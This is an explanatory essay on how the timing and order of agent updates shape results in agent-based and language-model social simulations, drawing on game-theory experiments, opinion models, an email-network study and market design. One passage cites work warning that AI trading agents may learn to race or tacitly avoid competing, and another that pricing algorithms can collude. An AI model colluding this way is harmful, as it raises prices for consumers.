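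When a simulation sends prompts in parallel, updating is synchronous only if the program waits for all the replies before it changes anything, so that every agent acts on the same information. If it applies each reply as soon as it arrives, the order depends on reply length and server load, and fixing the program's random seed won't reproduce that order in a second run. In a market like Magentic Marketplace, where buyers mostly take the first offer, server load could then determine who makes the sale.

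### A public goods game in alphabetical order

In a public goods game, each player privately decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues ran this game with GPT-4o-mini in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). In most versions, four players had $20 each and the multiplier was 1.6. A player who put in a dollar got 40 cents back, while the other three gained $1.20 between them.

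The adapted software had no built-in turn-taking, so the players' instructions set the order. Alice went first, and Bob, Casey and David each waited for the previous player to return from a side room, where players told a moderator their contributions. The amounts stayed private, so going later did not reveal what earlier players had contributed.

To test whether players give more if others know what they contribute, Sreedhar and colleagues removed the side room, so everyone could overhear each contribution. If the players kept to the same order, Alice decided before hearing any amount and David decided after hearing three. Removing the room therefore also turned a simultaneous game into a sequential one.

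Contributions rose from about 35% of players' money to about 60%, a much larger increase than the 6% in the human experiments used for comparison. Later players may have matched what they heard, which could explain part of the difference. In one of the human studies that Sreedhar and colleagues cite, participants wrote their contributions on a blackboard after each round, once everyone had decided. A simulation could do the same by collecting all four amounts privately and then announcing them.

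Order is a more direct problem in another of their experiments, in which Alice and Bob read sentences about unity before the game, while Casey and David read sentences about personal gain. The first pair contributed about 65% of their money and the second pair about 30%. Because the players who read about unity always went first, the experiment can't separate the effect of the sentences from the effect of position. The sentences probably account for much of the difference, since similar ones made people more generous in a related game. Swapping the two sets of sentences in half the runs would separate the two effects without any change to the software.

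### When the code breaks ties

Agents can also act in sequence when the modeller believes they act simultaneously. Terry and colleagues found an example in an open-source version of Cleanup, a shared-resource game in which agents earn rewards by collecting apples, which grow only if someone cleans the river. These agents learn by trial and error and don't use language models, but a language-model simulation needs the same kind of code to turn several replies into events.

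The program let all the agents choose an action from the same view of the grid, then carried out the actions in a fixed order. That order can affect how many squares the agents clean, even when their positions and choices are the same. An agent cleans the river with a beam that reaches up to five squares and stops at the first dirty one. Suppose two dirty squares lie in a line, and agents X and Y can both reach the near one, but only Y can reach the far one. If X fires first, it cleans the near square, and Y's beam then passes over it and cleans the far one. If Y fires first, it cleans the near square, and X has nothing left within reach to clean.

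Because the order followed the agents' labels, swapping two labels could change the result, a fault programmers call a race condition. The developers had missed this kind of tie, although their code picked a winner at random when two agents tried to enter the same square. According to Terry and colleagues, nobody noticed the fault for years. They don't report how much it changed what the agents learned.

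A similar problem occurred in Pursuit, a game in which eight agents try to surround 30 randomly moving targets. The program checked for captures only after the targets had moved again, so a pursuer could take up the right position and still miss its reward. Swapping two lines of code raised the total reward by 22% on average with one learning algorithm and by 16% with another.

Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) warn in *PettingZoo*, a paper on a software library for such games, that even slightly complex environments contain very many possible ties. Their library avoids the mismatch by giving each agent an up-to-date view just before it acts. A modeller who wants simultaneous moves can instead have the program collect every action before carrying any of them out, but the program still needs a fair rule for actions that conflict.

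### Opinions in rounds and one at a time

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran both synchronous and asynchronous versions of an opinion model. In the main experiments, 32 agents with different personas or areas of expertise answered a two-option question, which was either a maths problem or a political statement to agree or disagree with. In each of eight rounds, every agent read its neighbours' latest messages and answered again. The program labelled some neighbours as ones the agent tended to agree with and others as ones it tended to disagree with.

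Across 9,600 synchronous groups and four language models, opinions became stronger and groups increasingly moved towards consensus. On the maths problems, majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. On the political statements, they moved from left to right more often than the reverse.

The asynchronous version used only GPT-4o-mini. The program divided each of the eight steps into 1,000 slots and gave every agent a 0.05% chance of acting in each slot. Agents therefore updated four times on average, compared with eight in the synchronous version. An agent could read messages sent earlier in the same step.

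El and colleagues describe the results as similar, but their appendix reports only how well a fitted equation predicted the agents' answers. The equation estimates an agent's next answer from its persona, the question and its neighbours' answers. One version assumes that every agent reconsiders its answer at each step, and the other that only some do. The table gives the share of correct predictions for GPT-4o-mini when the equation started from the agents' first answers and predicted the rest of the run.

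| Prediction | Politics, together | Politics, one at a time | Maths, together | Maths, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents keep their first answer | 73.2% | 78.3% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| Equation, all agents reconsider | 76.9% | 66.0% | 67.4% | 54.9% |
| Equation, some agents reconsider | 80.0% | 80.4% | 70.0% | 65.3% |

When agents updated one at a time, the better equation led the assumption that nobody changes by only 2.1 points on politics and 1.0 on maths. When all agents updated at the same time, its lead was 6.8 points on politics and 11.4 on maths. The other equation did worse than assuming no change when agents updated one at a time, which makes sense because about 61% of agents don't act in a given asynchronous step.

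The first row also indicates how much opinions moved. On political statements, 27% of later answers differed from the agent's first answer when agents updated together, and 22% when they updated one at a time. On maths problems, the figures were 41% and 36%. Agents had half as many chances to change their answers in the asynchronous runs, which could explain the lower percentages. The appendix doesn't give the share of groups that reached consensus, corrected a wrong majority or moved to the right, so there is no evidence yet that those findings hold under both schedules.

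The asynchronous version also kept some of the delay that comes with rounds. On its turn, an agent sent its neighbours its current answer before choosing a new one, so they learned the new answer only at the agent's next turn, two steps later on average. Huberman and Glance found that old information could bring back cooperation even when players moved one at a time, so the results might differ if agents announced their new answers immediately.

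El and colleagues warn that synchronous updates can create oscillations. Their equation has symmetric links and the same kind of energy as Hopfield's network, so without randomness it could alternate between two states if all the agents updated at once. The prompts also leave out the agent's own previous answer, so two friendly agents that disagree and find each other persuasive could swap answers every round, like the copying pair.

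In most of the synchronous experiments, the largest group of agents never changed their answer, and the next largest group changed it more than twice. Synchrony may have caused some of these repeated changes, but so may chance, because El and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the models' answers varied from one attempt to the next. Counting changes per update under both schedules would help to separate these two causes, but the appendix doesn't include that count.

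In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) updated one random agent at a time to avoid oscillations, citing earlier work on simpler opinion models. Each prompt gave the agent's previous answer and the percentage of its peers who disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini could change when only a minority disagreed.

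An agent of the second kind may keep oscillating even when agents take turns. Suppose it changes its answer whenever at least 40% of its peers disagree, and its ten peers stay split five to five. Half of them disagree with either answer, so the agent changes its answer every time it acts. Goles's condition excludes this kind of negative self-influence. An agent that needed 70% disagreement would keep its answer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that the threshold differs between moving from yes to no and moving from no to yes, so a real model's threshold may be high enough in one direction to stop the cycle.

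### When to wake agents in an email network

A comparison with real emails shows the effects of scheduling most clearly. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 149 people from the email archive of the US energy company Enron. Each time the program activated an agent, the agent could reply to a message, start a new conversation or do nothing. A tenth of the accounts sent the messages their owners had sent in real life, because conversations tended to die out without them.

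They tested four ways of choosing when to wake agents:

- At fixed intervals, the program wakes everyone together, for example every three hours.
- With self-chosen times, it asks each agent when it will next check its mailbox.
- With hourly profiles, it draws times from each person's past activity at different hours of the day.
- With a fitted Hawkes process, it uses each person's weekly routine and recent activity.

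The table shows how far each simulation was from the real network, so lower numbers are better. The first column compares how many contacts people had (the degree distribution). Reciprocity is the share of links on which messages go both ways.

| Schedule | Number of contacts | Reciprocity | Daily rhythm | Weekend drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Self-chosen times | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
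| Hourly profiles | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Hawkes process | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Reciprocity across the whole Enron archive is 0.30, so the error under fixed intervals is about as large as the actual value. Miao and colleagues attribute this to agents writing too many messages. At three-hour intervals, 149 agents get 8,344 chances to write each week, while the median week in the archive had 127 emails. To match that, the agents would have to pass up about 98.5% of their chances, but language models tend to reply when a program asks whether they want to.

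Hourly profiles reproduced the daily rhythm fairly well but had the largest weekend error, because they don't vary by day of the week. A schedule based on real data can therefore introduce a pattern that the data don't contain.

A Hawkes process is a random clock that speeds up after each event. Unlike a Poisson clock, it gets a temporary boost each time it rings:

```
rate now = usual rate at this hour of the week
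           + sum over the agent's past events of
             α × β × e^(−β × time since the event)
```

Here α is the average number of further events that one event directly sets off, and β determines how quickly the boost fades. This α is unrelated to the synchrony rate. Suppose a person's baseline rate is 0.1 actions an hour, with α = 0.5 and β = 1 per hour. Right after an event, the rate jumps to 0.6. It falls to 0.28 after one hour and 0.12 after three, unless another event raises it. This produces bursts of activity separated by long gaps, as in real email.

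Miao and colleagues estimated the usual rates and α from emails sent before the simulated period, and set β from the typical gap between events. They left out the part of the full process in which one person's activity can speed up another's clock, so each agent's clock responded only to its own past events and the language model handled replies to other people.

A Hawkes model that generated emails without any language models came even closer to the real network on all four of these measures, with errors of 0.16 for the number of contacts, 0.09 for reciprocity, 0.08 for the daily rhythm and 0.02 for the weekend drop. The version with language models better reproduced short sequences of messages, such as who writes to whom within a day. Much of the network's realistic overall shape therefore seems to come from the fitted clock, so that shape isn't strong evidence that the language models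 understand how an office communicates.

The schedules probably differed in how often they woke agents as well as when. A schedule that woke agents together, but as rarely as the Hawkes process did, might have produced far fewer surplus messages. Miao and colleagues report similar problems with one-hour and five-hour intervals in an earlier version of the simulation. But even waking all 149 agents every five hours adds up to about 5,000 wake-ups a week.

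### How often agents are active

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that few studies test whether a collective result holds after a change in prompt wording, memory or the way agents interact. Their follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), includes a test of how often agents are active.

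Ye and colleagues simulated 100 social media users for 15 rounds. Each user had a fixed political stance, and those active in a round could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The study measured how strongly users preferred to interact with others of a similar stance, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means they interacted only with users of the same stance. Changing the probability that a user was active in a round shifted this measure by 0.068 with GPT-5.2 and by 0.103 to 0.108 with the three other models. It also shifted the share of interactions within the same political group by 3 to 7 percentage points.

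Of the four changes compared across all the models, only activity had a statistically significant effect on both measures in every model. Changing the length of the agents' memory affected both measures in three models. Rewriting the users' descriptions from bullet points to prose had a larger effect (0.194) than activity on GPT-5.2's preference for similar users, but almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5's.

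As in the email study, this change affects both timing and the number of actions. Over 15 rounds, a user who is active with probability 0.2 gets three turns on average, while one with probability 0.8 gets 12. More turns create more posts to answer and more interactions to count, so the preference for similar users could change even if the order of actions had no effect. A social media simulation could keep the average number of turns per user constant, as Grilo and Correia did for their players, by running for longer when users are less active.

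### Results that rest on one schedule

Ye and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.2 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The copies cooperated 98.2% of the time when the instructions to be strategic were written as a paragraph, and 23.0% of the time when they were written as a bulleted list with the same meaning. Both players chose simultaneously in every round, and Ye and colleagues did not vary the timing in this game. The effect of the wording could be larger or smaller if one player saw the other's move before choosing.

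El and colleagues' findings about consensus, correct answers and political drift come from synchronous rounds. Their test with newer models, in which 32 agents ran on GPT-5.6-sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also used synchronous rounds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's opinion networks update one agent at a time, and Sreedhar and colleagues' public goods games use a single alphabetical order.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had a better reason for using a single schedule in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They used language-model agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The people chose in rounds, so the agents did too. A player earned 7 from mutual cooperation and 10 from defecting against a cooperator, which corresponds to a temptation of b = 1.43 in Nowak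 and May's version.

Nine language models produced very different levels of cooperation. The closest match to human players, a version of Llama 4, cooperated 29% of the time on a grid of 625 players, compared with 37% for people. Its cooperation also fell early and then levelled off, as in the human experiment. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues checked whether their results changed with different personas, more varied randomness in the models' replies and a share of players who chose at random, but they kept the game in rounds in all of these checks.

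The simulated players cooperated about as much as people did, but they varied less from one another on the grid and responded differently to their neighbours' previous moves. In the older grid models, the effect of timing depended heavily on how players responded to their neighbours. Matching people's average cooperation when play proceeds in rounds is therefore weak evidence that these agents would also match people if each player could choose at any moment.

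## When is dependence on timing a flaw in the evidence, and when is it a finding?

Dependence on timing is a flaw when a modeller picks a schedule for convenience and then states a conclusion without saying that it depends on that schedule. It is a finding when the schedule represents something real, such as how quickly people can react, because the simulation then shows how that feature affects the outcome. Whether it is a flaw also depends on what the researcher concludes, since a result too fragile to support a forecast may still prove that something can happen.

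### Was the timing meant to represent anything?

Whether an assumption is core or accessory depends on the model's purpose, so the same line of code can be either. Suppose two researchers use the same program, in which agents negotiate in shuffled order. One wants to know whether the agents divide resources fairly, and shuffles them only because the program needs some order. The other wants to know whether agents that negotiate faster get better terms, so the order is part of the question.

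In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a case where dependence on timing would be a finding. They expect personal AI assistants to negotiate for their users at higher and higher frequency, and warn that this could benefit some users far more than others. They compare it with high-frequency share trading, which many researchers blame for the "flash crash" of 2010. Any simulation of that warning has to represent how fast agents act, and a program that gives every agent one turn per round leaves out the differences in speed that could produce the unequal benefits.

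Galán and colleagues explain how accessory assumptions get into a model unnoticed by dividing the work of building it into four roles. An expert on the subject describes it in ordinary language, a modeller turns the description into formal rules, a computer scientist adapts the rules to run on a computer, and a programmer writes the code. The modeller and the computer scientist both have to fill gaps, and either can create an artefact by doing so. Often one person plays several of these roles and never notices which assumptions came from the theory and which were added to fill gaps. Published papers also tend to describe the modeller's version, although the computer scientist's version produced the results.

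An artefact stops being one as soon as somebody discovers it. The claim that territory protects cooperation at b = 1.85 was a mistake, but it is true with the added condition that players update together. The usual remedy is therefore to correct the conclusion and keep the simulation. Galán and colleagues mention a well-known artificial stock market in which a supposedly neutral rule for mutating traders' strategies turned out to introduce a bias. Some of the model's most important conclusions still held after the bias was discovered.

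### What does it show if a result survives another schedule?

Philosophers of science call this kind of test robustness analysis. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins argued that every model contains false simplifications, but that if models with different simplifications produce the same result, the result probably depends on what they share. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. In 2006, the philosopher Michael Weisberg turned this idea into a procedure in which the researcher finds a result that recurs across several models, identifies the structure they have in common, and states a conditional claim that the structure leads to the result. In his main example, a poison that harms both predators and prey raises the number of prey relative to predators in many models.

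Galán and colleagues recommend something similar for simulations. The modeller keeps the core assumptions, varies the accessory ones, and accepts only conclusions that no variant contradicts. If the order of decisions is an accessory assumption, the modeller tries other schedules.

Taken literally, this rule is too strict, because it lets a single variant overturn a conclusion even if nobody thinks that variant resembles the world. For example, in one of Koglin and colleagues' opinion models, the group never settled if the program kept picking the same agent. That schedule is a useful warning about what can go wrong, but a poor reason to reject a claim about a group in which everyone gets a turn. The rule should apply only to variants that the theory allows and that the system under study might plausibly follow.

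A result can also survive changes in timing and still be wrong about the world. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins in 1993 that agreement among false models isn't by itself evidence about the world. The objection applies especially to timing tests, because the versions usually differ only in their schedule. If players copy their best-scoring neighbour in every version but real people don't, the model could give the same result under a hundred schedules and still be wrong about people. A successful test rules out timing as the source of the result, but the other assumptions need their own evidence.

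### Possible, likely, or caused by a particular mechanism

A critic might say that a result which changes with timing is worthless. How far that is right depends on the conclusion.

One run is enough to show that an outcome is possible in a model. Galán and colleagues describe a run as a formal proof that a model's rules are sufficient to produce what happened in it. Nowak and May proved in this way that players with no memory or foresight can go on cooperating, and later runs under other schedules cannot disprove this. But the proof holds only for the schedule used in the run. To say that the same outcome is possible in the world, a researcher has to argue that similar timing can occur there, as it does in Western Australia, where petrol stations are required to change their prices together.

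The absence of an outcome is much weaker evidence. Galán and colleagues point out that a result may turn up in only one run in a thousand. A researcher who does 30 runs would miss such a result 97% of the time, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the schedule makes the outcome impossible, no number of runs will produce it.

A reassuring result from a single schedule therefore deserves as much suspicion as an alarming one. Grilo and Correia found many settings of the spatial prisoner's dilemma in which nobody cooperated under synchronous updating but some players did when α was 0.1. In most of these, cooperation appeared as soon as a few players began to miss updates. In one, with strict copying, b = 1.7 and a tenth of the links rewired, it appeared only as α approached 0.1. If the players had been firms, and cooperating had meant keeping prices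 high, a synchronous test would have found no problem in the market. Brown and MacKay's price increases also depend on timing, since they need one firm to be faster than the other.

The case for treating dependence on timing as a flaw is strongest when a study concludes that an outcome is likely. Suppose a harm appears in 80% of runs when agents act simultaneously and in 5% when they act in random order. With a thousand runs of each, chance would rarely shift either figure by more than three percentage points. Yet the forecast for a real system could be 5%, 80% or something else, depending on when its agents act. More runs won't narrow that range, because they only show how the program behaves. Evidence about the real timing might narrow it.

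For causal claims, dependence on timing can be both a flaw and a finding. Galán and colleagues argue that artefacts make a model less valid only to the extent that its purpose is to identify causes, as it usually is in social simulation. The claim that fixed neighbours sustain cooperation is wrong at b = 1.85, because fixed neighbours aren't enough. But a timing test can also help identify causes, because it changes one thing and shows whether the result changes. When Huberman and Glance tested delayed scores, for example, they found evidence that old information was part of the cause. They could not have found this if the result had been insensitive to timing.

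### Is any update scheme realistic?

Modellers who want their schedule to match the world have to establish what the world's schedule is. Huberman and Glance considered a shared clock unrealistic in most social settings, but accepted that seasons and biological clocks can synchronize metabolism and reproduction. They argued that anyone who simulates a shared clock must justify it, and extended the criticism to simulations of evolution and the origin of life. Lawson and Park (2000), in *Asynchronous Time Evolution in an Artificial Society Mode*, still reported that most models of artificial societies used synchronous time.

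Grilo and Correia replied that updating strictly one agent at a time is just as artificial. Interactions take time, so an agent may have to decide before a neighbour's current interaction has produced a result. Even if interactions were instantaneous, information about them would take time to reach other agents. They also asked how a modeller could justify assuming that exactly one agent, or any other fixed number, is active at each step.

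Huberman and Glance's own description of social life supports part of this reply. They wrote that while one player is starting an interaction, another pair may be finishing theirs. But when they removed the common clock in their main experiment, they also removed this overlap, because each update was complete before the next one began.

The α scheme that Grilo and Correia prefer does allow overlap, since the players it selects all act on the same old information. But it is artificial in other ways. Every decision takes exactly one step, and every player has the same α, so the scheme can't represent a fast agent next to a slow one. No value of α should be treated as a realistic description of society, and Grilo and Correia mainly use the scheme to find out what happens between the two extremes.

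The overlap matters more when decisions take longer relative to the gap between them. Suppose an agent has eight neighbours, each of which decides once an hour, independently of the others. If a decision takes one second, the chance that at least one neighbour is in the middle of deciding at any moment is about 0.2%, and one-at-a-time updating is a good approximation. If a decision takes a minute, the chance is 13%, and if it takes half an hour, it is over 99%. A modeller can measure or estimate these durations for a particular system, which is more useful than a general view about whether societies update in step.

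### People cooperate more when they can react faster

Experiments with people show that timing can be a real cause of cooperation. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paired students anonymously for 60 seconds at a time in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points per minute, and mutual defection earned each 4 or 8. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 14 or 18 points per minute, while the cooperator earned nothing.

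In the continuous version, players could switch at any moment and see their partner's switches almost instantly. In another version, the minute had eight subperiods, and players learned their partner's choice only at the end of each. In the one-shot version, they made a single choice that counted. The payoffs and the length of the game were the same in all three. The table gives the median share of time that both players in a pair cooperated, once players had some practice.

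| Payoff for defecting against a cooperator | Payoff for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Players in the continuous version typically matched a defection in about 0.6 seconds, or 1% of the game. With payoffs of 18 and 4, a player who defected halfway through would gain about 0.08 points before the partner responded. If both then defected until the end, the first defector would lose about 2.9 points.

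The usual objection is that cooperation should unravel from the end. Each player wants to defect just before the other does, so both should keep moving their defection earlier. Friedman and Oprea, who build on earlier work by Roy Radner, answer that quick reactions leave little to gain from going first. Suppose a player cooperates until the partner defects, and only then defects too. Compared with perfectly timed defection, this player loses at most:

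```
(x + y − 10) × reaction time

x = payoff for defecting against a cooperator
y = payoff for mutual defection
reaction time = share of the game that passes before a player can respond
```

With payoffs of 18 and 4, a player who doesn't defect early stands to lose 0.12 points when reactions take 1% of the game, but 1.5 points when they take 12.5%. In the first case, a player who doesn't mind losing about a tenth of a point has little reason to defect early.

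Friedman and Oprea then tested the explanation in new sessions with 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 subperiods. Cooperation never became established with two or four subperiods. With more, it rose almost linearly as the reaction time fell, and with one-second subperiods it came close to its level in continuous time. Their formula predicted these results well, although it rests on simplifying assumptions they admit they can't fully justify. The experiments don't separate reaction time from simultaneity, because shorter subperiods reduce both the wait and the chance that two players switch together. Friedman and Oprea suggest alternating moves and built-in delays as further tests.

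The effect is the opposite of the one in Huberman and Glance's main simulation, where cooperation disappeared once players stopped moving in rounds. The two results are compatible because the simulated players on the grid don't anticipate anything, so the prospect of a quick response can't deter them from defecting. The students kept the same partner for a minute and could see that defecting would benefit them only briefly.

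Cooperation of this sort can harm consumers. Friedman and Oprea begin with ATPCO, a computer system that in the early 1990s let airlines change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion. If firms behaved like the students, a simulation with eight decision points could show no collusion at payoffs where firms that react within a second would collude most of the time.

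Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, repeated the 60-second game with other payoffs and Italian participants, who could switch about six times a second. Median cooperation among experienced players was 91%, within the range that Friedman and Oprea had found. Bigoni and colleagues also varied the length of the game and whether players knew when it would end:

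| Average length | Known ending | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 84% | 85% |
| 20 seconds | 79% | 47% |

These are medians over all the games, including the early ones. In short games, people cooperated much more when they knew when the game would end. Pedro Dal Bó had found the reverse in 2005, in short games played in separate rounds. With practice, people usually learn to defect sooner in games played in rounds, but in Bigoni and colleagues' games they learned to cooperate for longer.

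Bigoni and colleagues think random endings make it harder to learn which strategy pays. They ran additional games with the same varied lengths as the short random games, but announced each length in advance. Comparing the three versions, they concluded that the unpredictability of the lengths slowed the move towards cooperation more than their variation did. The contrast with games in rounds is less secure because it relies on other researchers' experiments. Still, it suggests that a modeller who divides continuous time into a few rounds could get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size.

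### Taking turns in a coordination game

Timing is also a cause in one result from game theory. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, studied games in which all players always receive the same payoff. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If they choose simultaneously in every round, they can stay at B forever, because neither gains by switching alone and neither can show the other that a switch is coming.

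If the players take turns, each choice stays in place while the other player decides. One player can then switch to A and accept a payoff of 0 for one period, because the other will do best by switching too, and both will earn 3 from then on. With a discount factor of δ, switching is worth 3δ per period on average, compared with 2 for staying at B, so staying at B forever can't be an equilibrium if δ is above two thirds.

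The argument requires both players to stay at A once they get there, and Lagunoff and Matsui proved that they do for any discount factor. Leaving A lowers a player's own payoff, so a player would leave only to avoid something worse later. But whoever carried out that threat would suffer just as much, and would do it only to avoid a still worse threat. Payoffs have a lower limit, so the threats can't keep getting worse. For patient players, the best outcome is therefore the only one that lasts. The result extends to any finite number of players and to random clocks, provided that no two players revise at the same moment.

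This result is consistent with the earlier proof that timing can't create or remove a rest state, because that proof holds the agents' rules fixed. Agents who make the best reply to the current state would stay at B even if they took turns, because an agent that switches alone lowers its current payoff. Lagunoff and Matsui's players look ahead, so a change in timing changes the rule they want to follow. A timing test that keeps the same rules under every schedule can miss this effect if the real agents would adapt.

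The theorem covers a narrow class of games. Lagunoff and Matsui cite a result by Prajit Dutta, which implies that in most other games very patient players can sustain almost any reasonable outcome even when they take turns. Relative speed can matter in some of those games. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2013) analysed players who can revise their plans at random moments before a deadline. When two players prefer different equilibria, which one they end up playing depends partly on how often each can revise.

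### When a market makes its traders simultaneous

Sometimes an institution chooses the update scheme. Most electronic exchanges process orders one by one as they arrive, and the earliest order at a given price has priority. A slightly faster trader can therefore buy at an outdated price before the seller can change it. In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions instead, in which the exchange collects all orders that arrive within a short interval, treats them as simultaneous, and matches them together.

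Suppose news breaks at a random moment and one trader reacts a millisecond sooner than another. On a continuous exchange, the faster trader is always first. If the exchange runs an auction every 100 milliseconds, the lead matters only when an interval ends between the two orders, which happens about 1% of the time. In the other 99%, both orders enter the same auction, and the traders have to compete on price.

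Synchronous updating within each interval suits a simulation of an exchange that collects orders and processes them in batches, as it does for a platform that holds sellers' proposals and releases them together. It does not suit a simulation of an exchange that trades continuously. If a simulated harm disappears when the modeller switches from continuous to batch trading, the result is a prediction that the same reform would remove the harm in a real market, which regulators could test.

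Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, apply this reasoning to AI traders. Such agents may learn to race, delay or avoid competing too hard if the market's rules reward it, so making each agent behave well on its own may not be enough. Inverso and colleagues see batch auctions as a way to weaken the race for speed, though prices would adjust less continuously. However, simultaneous moves don't protect customers in every market, as Conjeaud and colleagues found with pricing programs that had no memory.

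## How can a study test and report its sensitivity to timing?

A study can test its sensitivity to timing by rerunning the same model under other plausible schedules, with the same average number of updates per agent. It can then report the range of schedules over which its conclusion holds. This takes six steps:

1. Write down when the real agents act and what they know at that moment, or the range of possibilities if nobody knows.
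2. Run the model under the schedules that fit. Add synchronous and one-at-a-time updating for comparison, with several values of the synchrony rate α in between.
3. Keep the average number of updates per agent the same in every run.
4. Vary the random order of updates separately from all other randomness.
5. Let some agents act faster than others.
6. Report the spread of outcomes under each schedule and the point at which the conclusion stops holding.

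For the first step, Mathieu and Secq's *Environment Updating and Agent Scheduling Policies in Agent-Based Simulators* suggests asking whether the agents need to act simultaneously, and whether they should have equal turns, equal information and equal access to resources. Agents can have equal turns without equal information. If traders act one after another in each round, they all get one turn, but the last trader sees prices that the first one couldn't. A program can keep information equal by sending every agent its view of the world before any agent acts in that round.

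### Matching the number of updates

With 1,000 agents, one synchronous step makes 1,000 updates, so it is fair to compare it with 1,000 single updates. A step with partial synchrony makes 1,000 × α updates on average, so 1/α such steps match one synchronous step.

Suppose a researcher instead runs every scheme for 200 steps. Each agent updates 200 times under synchronous updating but only about 20 times at α = 0.1. If each step updates one randomly drawn agent, about 82% of the agents never update. Any difference in the results could then arise only because agents in some runs had updated far fewer times.

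Anything else that happens once per step needs the same correction. If food regrows by one unit per step, ten times as much food regrows per update at α = 0.1 as when every agent acts in every step. The program should schedule regrowth, ageing and measurement by rounds (1,000 updates) rather than by steps.

Even when shuffling and independent draws give agents the same average number of updates, independent draws update some agents more often than others. Over 200 rounds, the agents' totals have a standard deviation of 14 updates. Running the model both ways, as Axtell did, shows whether this inequality affects the results.

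Matching removes part of the effect if real agents that act faster also act more often in total. It then makes sense to run the comparison with matching to isolate timing, and again without it to show the combined effect of timing and number of actions.

### A worked example with 1,000 drivers

In the earlier example, drivers prefer the emptier of two roads. Here, 600 start on road A and 400 on road B, and an app reports the traffic on each road at regular intervals. Between reports, each driver reconsiders with probability α, and a driver who reconsiders switches roads if the last report showed theirs as busier. The claim to test is that traffic ends up evenly split.

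If every driver reacts to every report, all 1,000 swing back and forth as before. If only some react, the swings are smaller. They settle at a constant size when the busier road has about 1,000 / (2 − α) drivers, because enough drivers then leave it to make the other road as busy as it was. The swings stop only if the split lands on exactly 500 each, because then nobody has a reason to move.

The table gives the expected results after 200 rounds. The percentages between 0 and 100 are approximate and come from treating the random variation in each step as normally distributed.

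| α | Steps in 200 rounds | Runs that have settled at 500 each | Drivers on the busier road in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 0% | About 667 |
| 0.3 | 667 | 0% | About 588 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 5% | About 556 |
| 0.15 | 1,333 | 70% | About 541 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 100% | None left |
| One at a time | 200,000 | 100% | None left |

The claim holds up to α = 0.1 and fails from 0.3 upwards. In between, whether it holds depends on chance and on the length of the run. At α = 0.15, most runs have settled and the rest are still swinging, so an average over all of them would describe neither group. If the researcher had stopped after 200 steps instead of 200 rounds, only about 20% of these runs would have settled. At α = 0.2, a run needs roughly 4,000 rounds on average to settle.

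Differences in how often drivers react also matter. Suppose 100 drivers react to every report and the other 900 react to one report in 18. The average α is still 0.15, but the fast drivers always swing together, and almost no run settles.

The real timing determines which row of the table applies. If drivers reconsider about once an hour, at random moments, α is about 0.08 when the app reports every five minutes and about 0.4 when it reports every half hour. An even split is a reasonable prediction with five-minute reports, but with half-hourly reports the busier road would carry about 625 drivers.

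The number of runs limits how precisely a study can locate such a boundary. At α = 0.15, the estimated share of runs that settle would be accurate to within about six percentage points with 200 runs and about 20 percentage points with 20 runs.

### Separating the order from other randomness

In the driver example, chance affects only who reconsiders, but in most models it also determines the agents' starting states and some of their choices. The program can draw the update order from one stream of random numbers and everything else from another, so a researcher can change either stream without changing the other.

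For example, a study could run each of 20 starting populations with ten update orders, for 200 runs in total. The particular order matters if results differ widely among the ten runs of one population, but not if they differ only between populations. Using a single order throughout can hide the effect of the starting state, as it did under some of Fatès's rules.

Language models add randomness that the researcher often can't control. A study that uses them should therefore repeat some runs with the same starting state and update order to see how much the results still vary.

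### What the software does by default

NetLogo's *ask* command makes agents act one after another in random order. NetLogo also has *ask-concurrent*, which simulates concurrency by having agents take turns partway through their instructions, but its documentation advises against using it in new models. Synchronous updating takes two passes through the agents.

GAMA, another simulation platform, by default runs agents in the order the program created them. GAMA's *Runtime Concepts* says that this can create artefacts and shows how to shuffle the agents instead. GAMA also runs one type of agent after another by default, so shuffling within each type still leaves, for example, all the buyers ahead of all the sellers. Mixing the types requires a custom schedule. A modeller who moves a model from NetLogo to GAMA and keeps the defaults therefore changes the update scheme, even if the agents' rules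 stay the same.

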